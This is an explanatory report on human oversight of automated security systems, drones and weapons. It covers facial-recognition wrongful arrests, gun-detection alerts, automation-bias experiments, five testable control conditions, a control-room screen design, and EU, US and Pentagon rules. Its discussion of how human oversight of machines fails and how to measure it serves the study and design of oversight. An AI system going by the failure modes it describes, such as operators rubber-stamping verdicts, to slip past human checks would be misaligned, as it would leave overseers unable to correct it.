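Investigators and journalists study these cases because someone was killed, jailed or held at gunpoint. When a person stops a machine's mistake, there is usually nothing to investigate. If the principal had noticed the text message, the cancellation at 7.06 would have been one of thousands of uneventful alerts in the county since 2023. Likewise, nobody has a full list of the friendly aircraft that Patriot crews decided not to fire on.

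Even an important success can stay secret for years. In September 1983, the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov correctly judged that a satellite warning of an American missile attack was false. The public learned of it only in the 1990s.

Incident lists cannot show how often human control fails. Fourteen documented wrongful arrests would be a much higher rate of failure if police had made a few hundred arrests after facial recognition matches than if they had made a hundred thousand. The lists also cannot show how many false matches detectives noticed and dropped.

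Many failures also stay hidden. Miami's police ran 2,500 facial recognition searches from 2020 to 2024, which led to at least 186 arrests and 50 convictions, according to the AI Incident Database's summary of a Washington Post investigation. The police told fewer than 7 per cent of the defendants about the technology, and a defendant who does not know about a match cannot challenge it. These figures do not show how many of the other 136 or so arrests were mistakes, because prosecutors drop cases for many reasons.

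Published successes have the opposite bias. A Baltimore County councillor said officials had shown him examples in which Omnilert "helped prevent bad outcomes", but the district's public statement gave no details. *Can AI Technology Really Stop School Violence Before It Happens?* (Carder, 2026) mentions a system in another school district that identified six real firearms. This is evidence that such software can find guns, but it does not show how many alerts staff had to check or how many guns were missed.

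A student injured in a fatal shooting at Antioch High School in Nashville in January 2025 is suing Omnilert, alleging that its software was running but failed to identify the gunman's handgun before he fired. The court has not yet ruled on the allegation. If it is true, the reviewers made no mistake, because the software had not flagged the gun for them to review.

Baltimore County's alert figures are more informative than any single incident because they include the uneventful cases. They suggest that reviewers prevent far more unnecessary police visits than they fail to prevent. But the published figures do not show whether anyone later checked the alerts that reviewers dismissed, so one of those alerts could have been for a real gun.

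## What must a system provide for the person to be the one who decides?

A person decides only if their judgement can change what happens to the people affected. For that, an operator needs evidence, time, authority, a control that works, and a system that stays safe when nobody responds. Employers can test for all five. Trials support several screen designs, including one that makes the operator judge an alarm before seeing the machine's verdict, but even with these designs, people still follow many wrong verdicts.

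### Tracking and tracing

In 2018 the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed two conditions for meaningful human control, called tracking and tracing. Veluwenkamp (2022), in *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control*, says such conditions are meant to avoid responsibility gaps.

Tracking means that the system's behaviour responds to the relevant human reasons and to the facts that bear on them. In *Crisis Governance at the Joints*, a review of the ethics of drone swarms in disaster response, Longo (2026) argues that the system must both represent the facts accurately enough for the task and respond to the purposes and changing instructions of the people responsible. One way to check is to change the facts and see whether the behaviour changes. If the depot's gate would lock on an injured guard just as it would on an intruder, the system does not track a difference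 that matters to the company.

Tracing means that at least one person who designs, runs or uses the system both understands what it can do and accepts that others may hold them responsible for it. Suppose the supplier's engineer knows that the software confuses tools with weapons but assumes the operator will deal with it, while the operator accepts responsibility but doesn't know about the problem. Tracing then fails because neither person meets both conditions.

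Neither condition requires a person to approve each action, so a gate that locks by a fixed rule could satisfy both. Approval is also not sufficient, since an operator who presses "yes" all night could fail to meet either condition. The account also doesn't specify whose reasons are relevant. Software that avoids calling out guards because they cost money may track the security firm's reasons perfectly without tracking those of the person lying by the fence. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept this, and say that a system can be under meaningful human control and still serve a bad purpose.

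### Five conditions an employer can test

Nobody can tell from a screen whether a system responds to reasons, so the idea needs a more practical form. Longo cites Sterz and colleagues, who require that an overseer have the power to affect the outcome, access to the relevant knowledge, self-control and suitable intentions. The table lists five conditions for a control room based on these requirements.

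| Condition | What the operator needs | How to test it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Information | Evidence that could show the machine is wrong | Plant a wrong verdict and see whether the operator could have exposed it |
| Time | Longer than a careful check takes | Time the checks on busy shifts and compare the slowest with the time available |
| Authority | Permission to refuse, without a penalty | Find out what happened to the operators who refused most often |
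| Ability to intervene | A control that stops the response itself | Cancel a practice response and see whether everyone stands down |
| Safe state | A tolerable default when no answer comes | Leave a practice alarm unanswered, then disconnect the link |

All five conditions have to hold at once. If each holds in 90 per cent of incidents, independently of the others, the operator has real control in only 59 per cent. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) makes the similar point that catching an error depends on whether it is detectable, whether the overseer can recognise it and whether the available intervention works.

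Too little time can make wrong advice more harmful. In an experiment on AI advice in pathology, *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) found clear automation bias in about 7 per cent of judgements. Time pressure did not make this bias more frequent, though there may have been too few cases to tell. It did seem to pull people closer to the wrong answer.

Operators can have formal authority to override a system but face consequences that deter them from using it. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) says that overseers must know they may override the system and must be able to do so without damaging their careers. A company that ranks operators by alarms closed per hour breaks the second requirement even if it never forbids an override.

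The safe default when an operator doesn't answer depends on the action. The depot's gates can stay open and the power can stay on. A drone that loses its link can't just stop, so someone has to decide in advance whether it returns, lands or hovers, and what it may fly over. An unanswered alarm should pass to another person instead of disappearing from the screen, because the figure at the fence may be hurt.

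### Evidence first, verdict second

The order in which a screen presents information affects judgement. *Bias by Necessity* (2026) reports an experiment in which about 290 people read background information and estimated a quantity. They also saw an anchor, a number that tends to pull estimates towards it. The average estimate was 51 per cent of the way from the anchor to the true value when the anchor came before the background, and 68 per cent when it came after.

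This suggests playing the video before displaying a label such as "weapon", though the effect may be larger or smaller in a control room, where the operator sees a label rather than a number. Even then, the operator can't start with an open mind, because the alarm already implies that something is wrong and the software has chosen which seconds of video to play. A clip that starts well before the trigger, shown next to a wide view of the site, gives the operator a chance to see what the software left out.

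A stronger measure makes the operator commit to a judgement before seeing the machine's. This is one of several cognitive forcing functions, deliberate obstacles to accepting an answer without thinking. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca and colleagues (2021) tested them on 199 people online. Participants looked at pictures of meals and had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI recognised that ingredient in 75 per cent of the meals.

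Some participants had no AI help. Others saw the AI's suggestion and an explanation immediately. The rest faced one of three obstacles: they had to answer before seeing the suggestion, click a button to see it, or wait 30 seconds for it.

| Help from the AI | Found the right ingredient, all meals | Found it when the AI was wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 42% | 49% |
| Suggestion straight away | 56% | 8% |
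| Suggestion after an obstacle | 57% | 27% |

On meals where the AI was wrong, the obstacles more than tripled the success rate, but people without any AI still did far better. Participants followed the wrong suggestion 48 per cent of the time with an obstacle, compared with 64 per cent without one. The obstacles probably also made people less accurate when the AI was right. The averages imply that people found the right ingredient about 72 per cent of the time when a correct suggestion appeared straight away and about 67 per cent when it came after an obstacle.

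Answering first did no better than clicking or waiting, so the pause may matter more than committing to an answer. But a newer study, *Thinking Twice* (2026), supports answering first. Among its 130 participants, those who had to make their own attempt before consulting generative AI did better than those who had its help from the start and those who had no AI. They also consulted the AI more thoroughly.

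These designs do not work in every setting. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a test with 373 people in which three forcing designs failed to reduce the influence of biased AI recommendations on psychiatric judgements about the risk of violence. One possible reason is that a prediction about someone's future behaviour offers few facts to check, so pausing helps little. An operator looking at a figure on video has more facts to check, but perhaps not when the question is whether that figure is dangerous.

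Security staff may also need less forcing than the volunteers in these experiments did. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found that evidence of automation bias was weakest when experts did their usual kind of work, as they did in all four studies that found no bias. But the airport screeners who overlooked bombs that were not marked with a red frame are a reason not to rely on expertise. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) also criticizes most oversight experiments for using artificial tasks.

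Obstacles also annoy people. In Buçinca and colleagues' experiment, people tended to do worse with the designs they trusted and liked more, and *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) notes that the most effective obstacles often seem frustrating or cumbersome. An operator who has to judge first every time a fox sets off an alarm will soon press any button to get to the next screen. It makes sense to reserve these obstacles for alarms that could lead to a critical decision.

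The operator should be able to answer "can't tell". *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) found that people given AI advice suspended judgement less often, even when the advice was wrong. Paying them for accuracy only partly restored their caution. A "can't tell" button helps most if it brings up another camera view or calls in another person, because otherwise the operator still has to guess later.

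### What uncertainty and explanations add

A confidence figure can tell an operator which verdicts to doubt, provided the machine is less confident when it is wrong. Knowing which verdicts to doubt can matter more than accuracy. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a comparison of two AI systems whose accuracy differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach 76 per cent reliability, people had to review 39.2 per cent of the first system's work and 29.6 per cent of the second's, probably because the second gave better signals about which answers needed review.

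Trials of confidence displays have had mixed results. *Engaging with AI* (2025) found that showing the AI's confidence significantly improved decisions, but in Buçinca and colleagues' experiment, adding a confidence notice to the explanation brought no significant further benefit. Real threats are much rarer on site than in tests, so the confidence figure on the screen should be based on the site's own alarms.

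A single percentage can also hide the reason for doubt. Longo describes experiments in which drones estimated a casualty's heart rate from the air. The method failed in a third of recordings and was sensitive to movement, blood, dirt and skin tone. An operator who sees "72 per cent" cannot tell which of these is the problem. Longo recommends showing conflicts between sensors and marking any value that the software inferred rather than measured. An operator who sees "object half hidden by the fence post" knows to try another camera.

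Explanations help when checking them takes less effort than doing the task yourself. *AI Watchdog* cites five studies with 731 people in which explanations reduced overreliance only under that condition. *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* tested whether leaving out part of an explanation would make people think harder. In one study, people looked for the shortest path through a network, and in the other they corrected spelling and grammar. Partial explanations reduced reliance on wrong suggestions, but full ones reduced it more, perhaps because full solutions to these tasks are easy to check.

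The operator can check an explanation such as "There is no work order for tonight" by opening the list of work orders and seeing when it was last updated. With "Movement pattern typical of intruders", the operator has no way to check the comparison and would have to judge the movement again.

Operators also need to know which check would expose a mistake. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* describes a study in which 36 people supervised an AI agent that wrote software. They felt confident but missed defects that caused no visible error, because they ran general checks instead of looking for evidence about the particular fault. Similarly, replaying the same security clip three times feels thorough, but it cannot show a control-room operator that the person on screen is an electrician who swapped shifts.

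The system must make refusing a recommendation as easy as approving it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which 2,784 people checked labels that an AI had suggested. They corrected fewer wrong labels when a correction took extra effort. A screen with one button for "approve" and a compulsory text box for "refuse" therefore favours approval.

### A second approver

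A company can require two approvals for a serious action, from two people or from a person and a machine. Huang, Wang and colleagues (2025) show the trade-off in *Application of human-in-the-loop hybrid augmented intelligence approach in security inspection system*. They collected 33,819 X-ray images of bags from a hub airport, along with the decisions of more than 100 screeners, and later ran detection software on the same images. An expert then judged which decisions were right. Most of the contraband was power banks, so the figures are weak evidence about bombs. The results below combine the published counts.

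| Who has to reject the bag | Contraband found | Harmless bags rejected |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The screener | 90.3% | 1,224 |
| The software | 96.1% | 4,952 |
| Both | 86.3% | 479 |
| Either | 100% | 5,697 |

The 100 per cent figure is misleading because the count leaves out any contraband that both the screener and the software missed. Huang and colleagues also make the arrangement in which both must reject look safer than it was, because their table counts as found 840 items that the software detected but the screeners let through.

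Requiring the screeners and the software to agree before flagging a bag protected many more innocent passengers but missed more contraband. It would have protected even more passengers if the screeners and the software had made their mistakes independently, because both would then have flagged about 241 harmless bags instead of 479. Two human approvers may share even more mistakes, especially if the second sees the first one's decision before the evidence. The second person should therefore look at the video and answer privately.

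Requiring two approvals makes sense for an action that can wait a minute and would do great harm if it were wrong, such as cutting the depot's power to clear a suspected intruder from the yard. Calling an ambulance should not require two approvals, because it can't wait.

### A cancellation that reaches everyone

Kenwood's reviewers were right to cancel the alert, but the police never acted on the cancellation, so cancellations need as much attention from designers as alerts do. A cancellation sent as an ordinary message can go unread below the alarming picture that came before it. If everyone instead opens the same shared incident record, the picture changes to "cancelled" wherever someone has it open as soon as a reviewer cancels the alert.

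Someone who heard about the alert by phone, or an officer with only a screenshot, can't see the record. The system therefore has to keep a list of everyone who received the alert and prompt each of them to acknowledge the cancellation. A staff member phones anyone who doesn't. Whoever passes an alert on outside the system has to add the new recipient to the list, and the police dispatcher should check the record again before officers arrive. The main evidence for these measures is the failure at Kenwood, so a school or company would have to test them in drills.

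### Training with planted mistakes

Operators cannot practise catching mistakes that rarely happen. AHRQ, the US government's healthcare research agency, warns that clinicians may also become less vigilant when an AI rarely errs. Airport screeners have the same problem because they rarely see bombs, so airports insert fake weapons into X-ray images, a method called threat image projection.

The screener learns at once whether they reported the threat or missed it. The airport also records the hit rate. Under European rules, screeners at many airports must retrain and pass a test before they return to work if their hit rate falls below a minimum. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, found an average hit rate of 88 per cent at one European airport.

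That figure may overstate the screeners' performance, because a screener can learn to spot flaws in the planted images instead of weapons. Fifty-one of the screeners rated 600 of these images. Judging by their ratings, 34 per cent contained a visible flaw or an unrealistic scene, such as a gun passing through the heel of a shoe or lying on top of a small purse. The share was 65 per cent for images of loose items in trays, but only 8 per cent for images of bags.

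A control room could test its operators with three kinds of planted case: a harmless clip wrongly labelled "weapon", a staged break-in wrongly labelled "harmless", and an actor climbing the fence while the software's alert is switched off. Only the last tests whether operators still notice what the software misses. Each case needs a hidden marker that stops it from reaching the police, because an exercise that brought armed officers to the site would be worse than most of the mistakes it is meant to prevent.

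Classroom training has had less consistent results. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) found in three experiments with medical tasks that warnings made people less likely to adopt an AI's bias. *Review of the Basics of Cognitive Error in Emergency Medicine* reports mixed results from teaching people to make themselves think again. In one randomised trial, mental health professionals made fewer diagnostic errors after such training, but medical students in another study did not improve.

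### Why a low override rate proves nothing

Companies can easily count how often operators overrule the machine, but a low rate can mean that the machine is excellent, that the operators have stopped looking, or that refusing gets them into trouble. Suppose three operators each receive 1,000 recommendations, of which 20 are wrong.

| Operator | Override rate | Wrong recommendations overturned | Right recommendations overturned |
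| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 2% | 20 of 20 | 0 of 980 |
| B | 2% | 1 of 20 | 19 of 980 |
| C | 0% | 0 of 20 | 0 of 980 |

A and B have the same override rate, but only A exercises any control. C has the lowest rate and never stops a mistake. The useful measures are the two on the right, which give justified and unjustified overrides as shares of the cases where each was possible.

The airport figures illustrate these measures with real decisions. If the screeners had been reviewing the software's rejections, they would have overruled 40 per cent of them, including 90 per cent of the wrong rejections and 10 per cent of the right ones. But they decided without seeing the software's verdicts, and might have followed more of the wrong verdicts if they had seen them.

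A company can calculate such figures only if it knows which recommendations were wrong. Planted cases provide that knowledge, but many are needed. An operator who catches 18 out of 20 has a hit rate of 90 per cent, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 68 to 99 per cent. Even that rough estimate would take five months at one planted case a week, so a small control room will learn more by pooling the results of all its operators. It also helps to record operators' first and final answers. *More Isn't Always Better* (2026) measures how far people rely on an AI by the difference between the two, and this method works on ordinary alarms as well as planted ones.

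Intervention time should be measured from the machine's mistake until its effect stops, and the slowest cases matter most. Suppose a gate locks after 15 seconds. If operators usually cancel within eight seconds but one cancellation in ten takes longer than 15, operators have no control in those slow cases. At Kenwood, the measurement should have continued past the cancellation until the police stood down.

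### Operators as handlers

Wood (2026), in *AI, Trust, and Teaming*, argues that people who work with autonomous systems in war and medicine should think of themselves as handlers, like the soldiers who work with assault dogs. Handlers trust a dog because they have trained with it and know what upsets it, even though they can't see into its mind. Wood thinks this familiarity is also more useful than transparency for AI systems whose inner workings nobody can follow.

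Wood's proposal involves the handler at every stage of the system's life. Handlers take part in its training, see its mistakes and try to trick or break it. In the field, they decide whether conditions are safe enough to let it act, and they can refuse an order to use it. Afterwards, they help find out what went wrong and have a say in any retraining. Because handlers choose when to let the system act, they answer for the result, which is how Wood would close the responsibility gap.

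Wood acknowledges that the analogy with dogs has limits, because networked machines can repeat one error in many places, while one dog's mistake does not spread to other dogs. People can also become too attached to machines. Wood cites a report of a bomb-disposal soldier who ran 164 feet under machine-gun fire to retrieve a robot.

Software can also change overnight, which is a bigger problem for the analogy than Wood acknowledges. After a supplier's update, a handler may still trust instincts formed on the earlier version. The handler would have to repeat at least some of the testing after every update. Instinct also needs feedback, which control rooms seldom provide.

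The model could also turn the handler into a moral crumple zone, because an employer could easily assign the responsibility without the powers that Wood proposes. Holding handlers responsible is fair only if they have those powers. Security firms mostly buy finished products, so their operators will seldom take part in the original training. Operators could still spend two weeks trying to fool the software at their own site before it goes live, with the right to delay the launch if they succeed too often. Wood's article argues for the model but reports no trial. A trial could plant mistakes and test whether operators who had tried to fool the software caught more of them than those who hadn't.

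### Control of a swarm

In a drone swarm, there may be no single movement for a person to approve, because the group's behaviour emerges from simple local rules that each drone follows. Longo therefore proposes judging human control by what operators can see, how the system shows uncertainty, whether operators can contest and override it, and how their organisation reviews their decisions. People set the mission's purpose and boundaries and make the morally important classifications, while the drones navigate, map and search by themselves.

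Suppose twelve drones search a flooded district and colour each street green when they have found nobody there. Boats will skip the green streets, so the rescue commander, who never needs to steer a drone, must still know which of those streets the cameras saw clearly and which lay under trees. Longo warns that people may become eligible for rescue only if the system can see them. A third colour for "could not see" would let the commander decide whether to send boats to those streets.

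Some developers want swarms to take over tasks when sensors suggest that the operator is overloaded. This could help a tired operator, but it also lets the machine judge when the person is fit to decide. Longo would require the system to show when and why it takes over, and to let the operator reverse the change. The organisation should also log what the operator could see at the time, because a log that records only "approved" makes the operator look responsible for information they never had.

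Longo's report reviews other people's research and does not test these conditions. It also leaves open how to tell meaningful control from control that exists only in procedures. Testers could start by planting errors, such as hiding a dummy casualty in a green street and measuring how long the commander takes to send the drones back.

### The depot's screen and procedure

These conditions lead to the following design for the 2.40 a.m. alarm. The timings are starting values, which the bus company would have to test with its own operators during busy shifts.

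1. The screen plays the half-minute of video before the alarm beside a live wide view, with no outline and no label. It says only "North fence, vibration".
2. The operator chooses "nobody", "person", "person in danger" or "can't tell". The software's verdict appears after the choice, or after ten seconds if there is none. "Can't tell" brings up the next camera.
3. The verdict separates what the sensors recorded from what the software infers: "One person. Long object, half hidden, type unknown. No work order for tonight. List last updated at 17.10." A button beside the last line calls the night contact on a stored number.
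4. Each possible action appears with its effect on the person and its default: "Lock north gate. The person could not leave. If you do not answer, it stays open." The buttons for approving and refusing are the same size, and each takes one press.
5. The operator can call the police or an ambulance at any time without approval. The draft message to the police says "long object, not identified", and the word "weapon" can enter it only if the operator types it.
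6. Cutting the power needs a second approval from the duty supervisor, who sees the video before the operator's answer. If somebody is touching the high-voltage equipment, the operator can cut the power alone.
7. If the operator has not responded within 20 seconds, the alarm also goes to the supervisor. If the link to the site fails, the gates still open from the inside, the power stays on and the drone flies back to its box.
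8. The guard, the police dispatcher and the night contact are all on the incident's list of recipients. When the operator cancels, each of them has to acknowledge it, and the operator phones anyone who has not done so within 30 seconds.
9. The log stores what was on the screen, the operator's first and final answers, and a short spoken reason for any critical decision. Refusals do not count against the operator's speed targets.

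If the figure is the electrician, the call in step 3 may confirm it, as long as the night contact knows about the swapped shift or can reach the foreman. If neither answers, the operator can still use the loudspeaker to ask the figure who they are before locking anything.

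## What do laws and official policies require?

Very few rules require a person to approve each action a security machine takes. Most require only that somebody can understand the machine and stop it, or that a council or senior official approves it before use. The European Union's AI Act gives the most detail on what the person in charge must be able to do, but those duties do not apply until December 2027. In the United States, city councils and a few state laws set most of the limits on police robots. The U.S. military's main policy permits weapons that choose their own targets.

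### Human oversight in the EU AI Act

The AI Act puts its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems, which it lists by purpose. The company that develops such a system must design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Under the official text, the European Commission's *Article 14*, the system must enable those people, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for faults
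- stay aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- interrupt it with a stop button or something similar, so that it halts in a safe state.

Article 14's list covers most of what a control-room operator needs, but it sets no minimum time for using the five abilities. An operator with only four seconds could hardly oversee anything "effectively". The stop button it describes also stops only the AI system, not people acting on its alerts. At Kenwood High School, the police came even though the safety staff had overridden the software's output.

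Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires human oversight to match the system's risks, its autonomy and the setting. It does not generally require a person to approve an action beforehand, so a gate that locks after fifteen seconds unless the operator cancels could comply.

Article 26(2) separately requires the organisation that uses the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. A commentary on the Act, *EU AI Act human oversight*, takes authority to mean that the overseer can overrule the system without asking permission. On this reading, an operator whose manager reviews every override as an exception lacks that authority. This interpretation is sensible, but courts have not yet had a chance to confirm it.

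Much security software may fall outside these duties. The high-risk list includes identifying people remotely by their faces or other physical features, certain police uses such as judging how reliable evidence is, and safety components in services such as the electricity supply. Software that detects a person at the bus depot's fence without identifying them is probably not on the list, and a gun detector may not be either. The Act also exempts systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes.

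High-risk systems were originally due to comply from 2 August 2026. Six days earlier, an amending law called the Digital Omnibus on AI came into force, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). The law firm Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new date for the listed purposes as 2 December 2027. *Article 14*, on artificialintelligenceact.eu, gives 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as lifts, which already have to meet EU safety laws.

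### Two people must confirm a face match, with exceptions

Article 14 comes closest to requiring approval in its rule on remote biometric identification, which means recognising people at a distance, usually by their faces. Nobody may act on a match unless at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. The rule does not require them to agree on what should happen to the person identified.

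Recital 73, one of the Act's introductory notes, makes the check easier to satisfy. In the copy published by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, it allows the two people to work for the same organisation and one of them to be the system's operator. Under the recital, a log of their separate checks could be enough to show compliance. Neither text requires the second person to use different evidence, so a resemblance could mislead both of two officers comparing the same pair of photographs, as it apparently misled the witness who picked out Robert Dillon.

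The rule also has a large exception for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum, where it does not apply if EU or national law treats a second check as disproportionate. The exception has to come from the law, so a police force cannot exempt itself. But a country that uses the exception could require two people to confirm a match at a stadium gate and only one before an arrest, where a mistake does much more harm.

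Stricter limits already apply to live facial recognition. Since February 2025, Article 5 has banned police from using it in public places except for a few purposes, which Mishcon de Reya also reproduces. Police may use it to search for missing people and victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation, to prevent an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, and to find suspects in certain serious crimes. A court or independent authority must approve each use in advance, although in an emergency police can start first and apply within 24 hours. Police also may not make a decision that harms someone's legal position based on the match alone.

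The court approves the search and can refuse one that is too broad. It does not approve the individual matches, which may number in the hundreds, so it cannot notice when an officer has just stopped the wrong man.

### Dallas and the ordinary law on deadly force

American rules on police robots developed from particular decisions. In July 2016 a gunman in Dallas killed five police officers and held out in a college building for hours. When negotiations failed, officers attached about a pound of explosive to a bomb-disposal robot, drove it to him by remote control and detonated the explosive. This was the first known case of American police killing someone with a robot.

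People made every decision in Dallas, including the decision to detonate. In 2018, a grand jury declined to charge the officers. The Supreme Court's 1989 decision in *Graham v. Connor* set the constitutional test for police force, which is the same for a robot as for a rifle. The force must be reasonable from the perspective of "a reasonable officer on the scene".

The test is awkward to apply to remote force. A robot's operator is not on the scene, sees only what the camera shows and may be in no danger. A court could reasonably expect such an operator to wait longer than an officer facing a gun, but the test does not specify how much longer. *New US policy on autonomous weapons flawed*, a 2023 review by the Harvard Human Rights Clinic with Human Rights Watch, also pointed out that the United States had no government-wide policy on autonomous weapons in policing or border control.

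### California makes councils decide

California's AB 481, in force since January 2022, requires a city council or other elected body to approve a written policy before local police can acquire or use "military equipment". The definition includes remotely piloted drones and ground robots, whether or not they carry weapons. Before approving the policy, the council must find that no reasonable alternative would keep officers and civilians as safe, and that the policy protects the public's welfare and civil rights. The police then report each year on how they used the equipment, and the council decides whether to renew its approval.

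AB 481 leaves it to local policy whether armed robots are allowed and who must approve a particular use. It guarantees political control, since councillors can forbid a type of use in advance or withdraw permission afterwards, but they have no role during an incident.

In 2022, while San Francisco's Board of Supervisors was preparing the city's policy, one supervisor added a sentence forbidding robots from using force against anyone. The police replaced it with a sentence allowing them to kill with robots when lives were at imminent risk and no other option was as good. On 29 November, the board approved an amended version by 8 votes to 3. Under that version, officers would have had to try or rule out other tactics first, and only a few of the department's most senior officials could have authorised using a robot to kill.

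A week later, after protests, the board reversed itself, barring the police from using robots to kill and sending the question back to a committee. The version it abandoned had kept a human in the loop by requiring senior approval. Opponents worried about the militarisation of the police and about how easy killing might become at a distance, and the approval requirement addressed neither concern.

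### Axon stopped, but no law made it

In June 2022, days after a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas, the Taser manufacturer Axon announced a plan for drones that could fire Tasers inside schools. A person would have operated each drone remotely. Axon's AI ethics board had voted 8 to 4 weeks earlier against a limited trial with police. Axon paused the project within days, but nine members of the board resigned.

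The ethics board could advise Axon but not stop it, and the vote did not bind other companies. Four years later, Mithril Defense's drones in Florida schools carry pepper gel instead of Tasers. They raise many of the same questions about whether a distant pilot can pick out the attacker.

### State bans depend on the weapon

Federal aviation law prohibits flying a drone with a dangerous weapon unless the FAA allows it. Some states have also banned armed police drones, but the bans cover different weapons. In 2015 North Dakota barred police from using drones armed with lethal weapons but did not ban Tasers or pepper spray. Virginia prohibits state and local agencies from deploying "weaponized" drones, with narrow exceptions. In 2023 Illinois banned police drones from carrying any lethal or non-lethal weapon, including chemical irritants.

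A police force therefore could not fly its own pepper-gel drone in Illinois, but North Dakota's ban on lethal weapons would not prevent it from doing so there. All three laws apply only to aircraft, so they do not cover a ground robot carrying explosives, like the one in Dallas.

A ban of this kind is easier to enforce than a standard of human control, because an inspector can see whether a drone carries a weapon but not whether its pilot is paying attention. But the ban doesn't prevent drones from contributing to harm in other ways. For example, if the pilot of an unarmed drone mistakes a lighter for a gun, police may send armed officers to the scene.

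### What "appropriate levels of human judgment" means

The US Department of Defense has had a policy on autonomous weapons since 2012. The current version, Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires weapons to let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It binds only the department and does not cover cyber operations or unarmed drones.

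The Congressional Research Service (2026), which advises Congress, explains that the phrase calls for human involvement in deciding how, when, where and why to use a weapon. It does not require a human to approve each attack. A commander can assess an area, decide that the weapon is suitable and launch it, and the weapon can then find and attack targets by itself. The agency's *Defense Primer* (2026) adds that US policy does not prohibit lethal autonomous weapons, contrary to many news reports.

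The directive never defines "appropriate". According to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, American diplomats said in 2016 that the vagueness was deliberate, because the right amount of judgment depends on the situation. A weapon that shoots down missiles over an empty sea does need less supervision than one looking for fighters in a town, but a standard that changes with every situation makes it hard to show that anyone has broken it.

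Other parts of the directive are more definite. A weapon must complete its attack within the time and area its commander intended, or else stop or ask the operator for further input. The controls must show the system's status and make clear which actions the operator performs and which are automatic. Such controls might have helped the Patriot officer who ordered the launchers made ready in 2003 without realising that the system would then fire.

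Senior officials must also approve an autonomous weapon before formal development and again before the military fields it. Several kinds of weapon are exempt from this review:

- semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected
- supervised weapons that defend bases, crewed vehicles or deployed drones against objects such as incoming missiles
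- weapons that use non-lethal, non-physical means, such as jamming, against equipment.

A Patriot battery in automatic mode probably counts as a supervised defensive weapon. These weapons are exempt because a mass missile attack happens too fast for anyone to approve each shot. But that reason applies only if the target really is a missile, and in both Patriot shootdowns the software wrongly identified the target as one.

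The review may have had little practical effect in its early years. In a 2023 article on the revised directive, Breaking Defense reported that no weapon had been required to go through the review as of 2019, and that officials can waive it for urgent military need. Congress has since passed a provision on notification of such waivers, recorded in AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*.

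### Where the categories blur

Whether a weapon needs the review depends partly on how the military uses it. Just Security gives the example of Anduril's Altius drone, which can find and track targets by itself. Anduril has marketed the drone as having an operator on the loop, but its chief executive said in 2023 that a person still had to approve each attack. The same drone could therefore count as autonomous or semi-autonomous, depending on its settings and orders.

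The "specific groups of targets" that an operator may select are also hard to define. In an example from Just Security, a commander sends a drone swarm to attack a particular formation of tanks that aerial reconnaissance detected 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the formation has scattered. If the drones then search the area for individual tanks, it is unclear whether they are still attacking the group the commander chose or selecting their own targets.

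Officials sometimes describe a stricter practice than the directive requires. In June 2026 a Pentagon official told reporters that a human is always in the loop for critical decisions, according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*. That may be true of current operations, but commanders could end the practice without violating the directive.

### The Pentagon's overdue revision

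On 5 June 2026, President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year. The order, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), calls for faster adoption of military AI that respects the chain of command. It requires controllability, which it defines as the ability to monitor a system and its outcomes and "take corrective action as needed", but it does not define appropriate human judgment. The deadline was 3 September, but the Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version, so the 2023 text remains the public standard.

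A draft defence bill that the Senate Armed Services Committee finished on 10 June would put more specific duties into law. It would keep the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" and list what this involves. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), operators would have to be able to supervise a weapon, intervene or end its operation, and fall back on manual control. The system would have to give them adequate monitoring data and record how it selected targets. The draft would also ban using AI to decide to launch a nuclear weapon.

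Even this draft does not require approval of each attack, and it urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology. But it would make the standard easier to enforce, because an investigator could check whether a weapon had a working way to end its operation, but not whether an undefined level of judgment was "appropriate".

### What governments agreed in Geneva

On 21 November 2026, the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts weapons such as landmines and blinding lasers, agreed to start developing rules on autonomous weapons. Some headlines called the result a breakthrough and others a collapse. *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (The New Indian Express, 2026) emphasised the path to an agreement. *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (Bot Mutiny, 2026), which summarises the Guardian's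 reporting, emphasised that the parties had not agreed to make the rules a binding treaty.

Both descriptions fit the decision. Governments are "to elaborate by consensus" an instrument that may carry no legal obligations. The decision itself does not require governments to keep a human in or on the loop.

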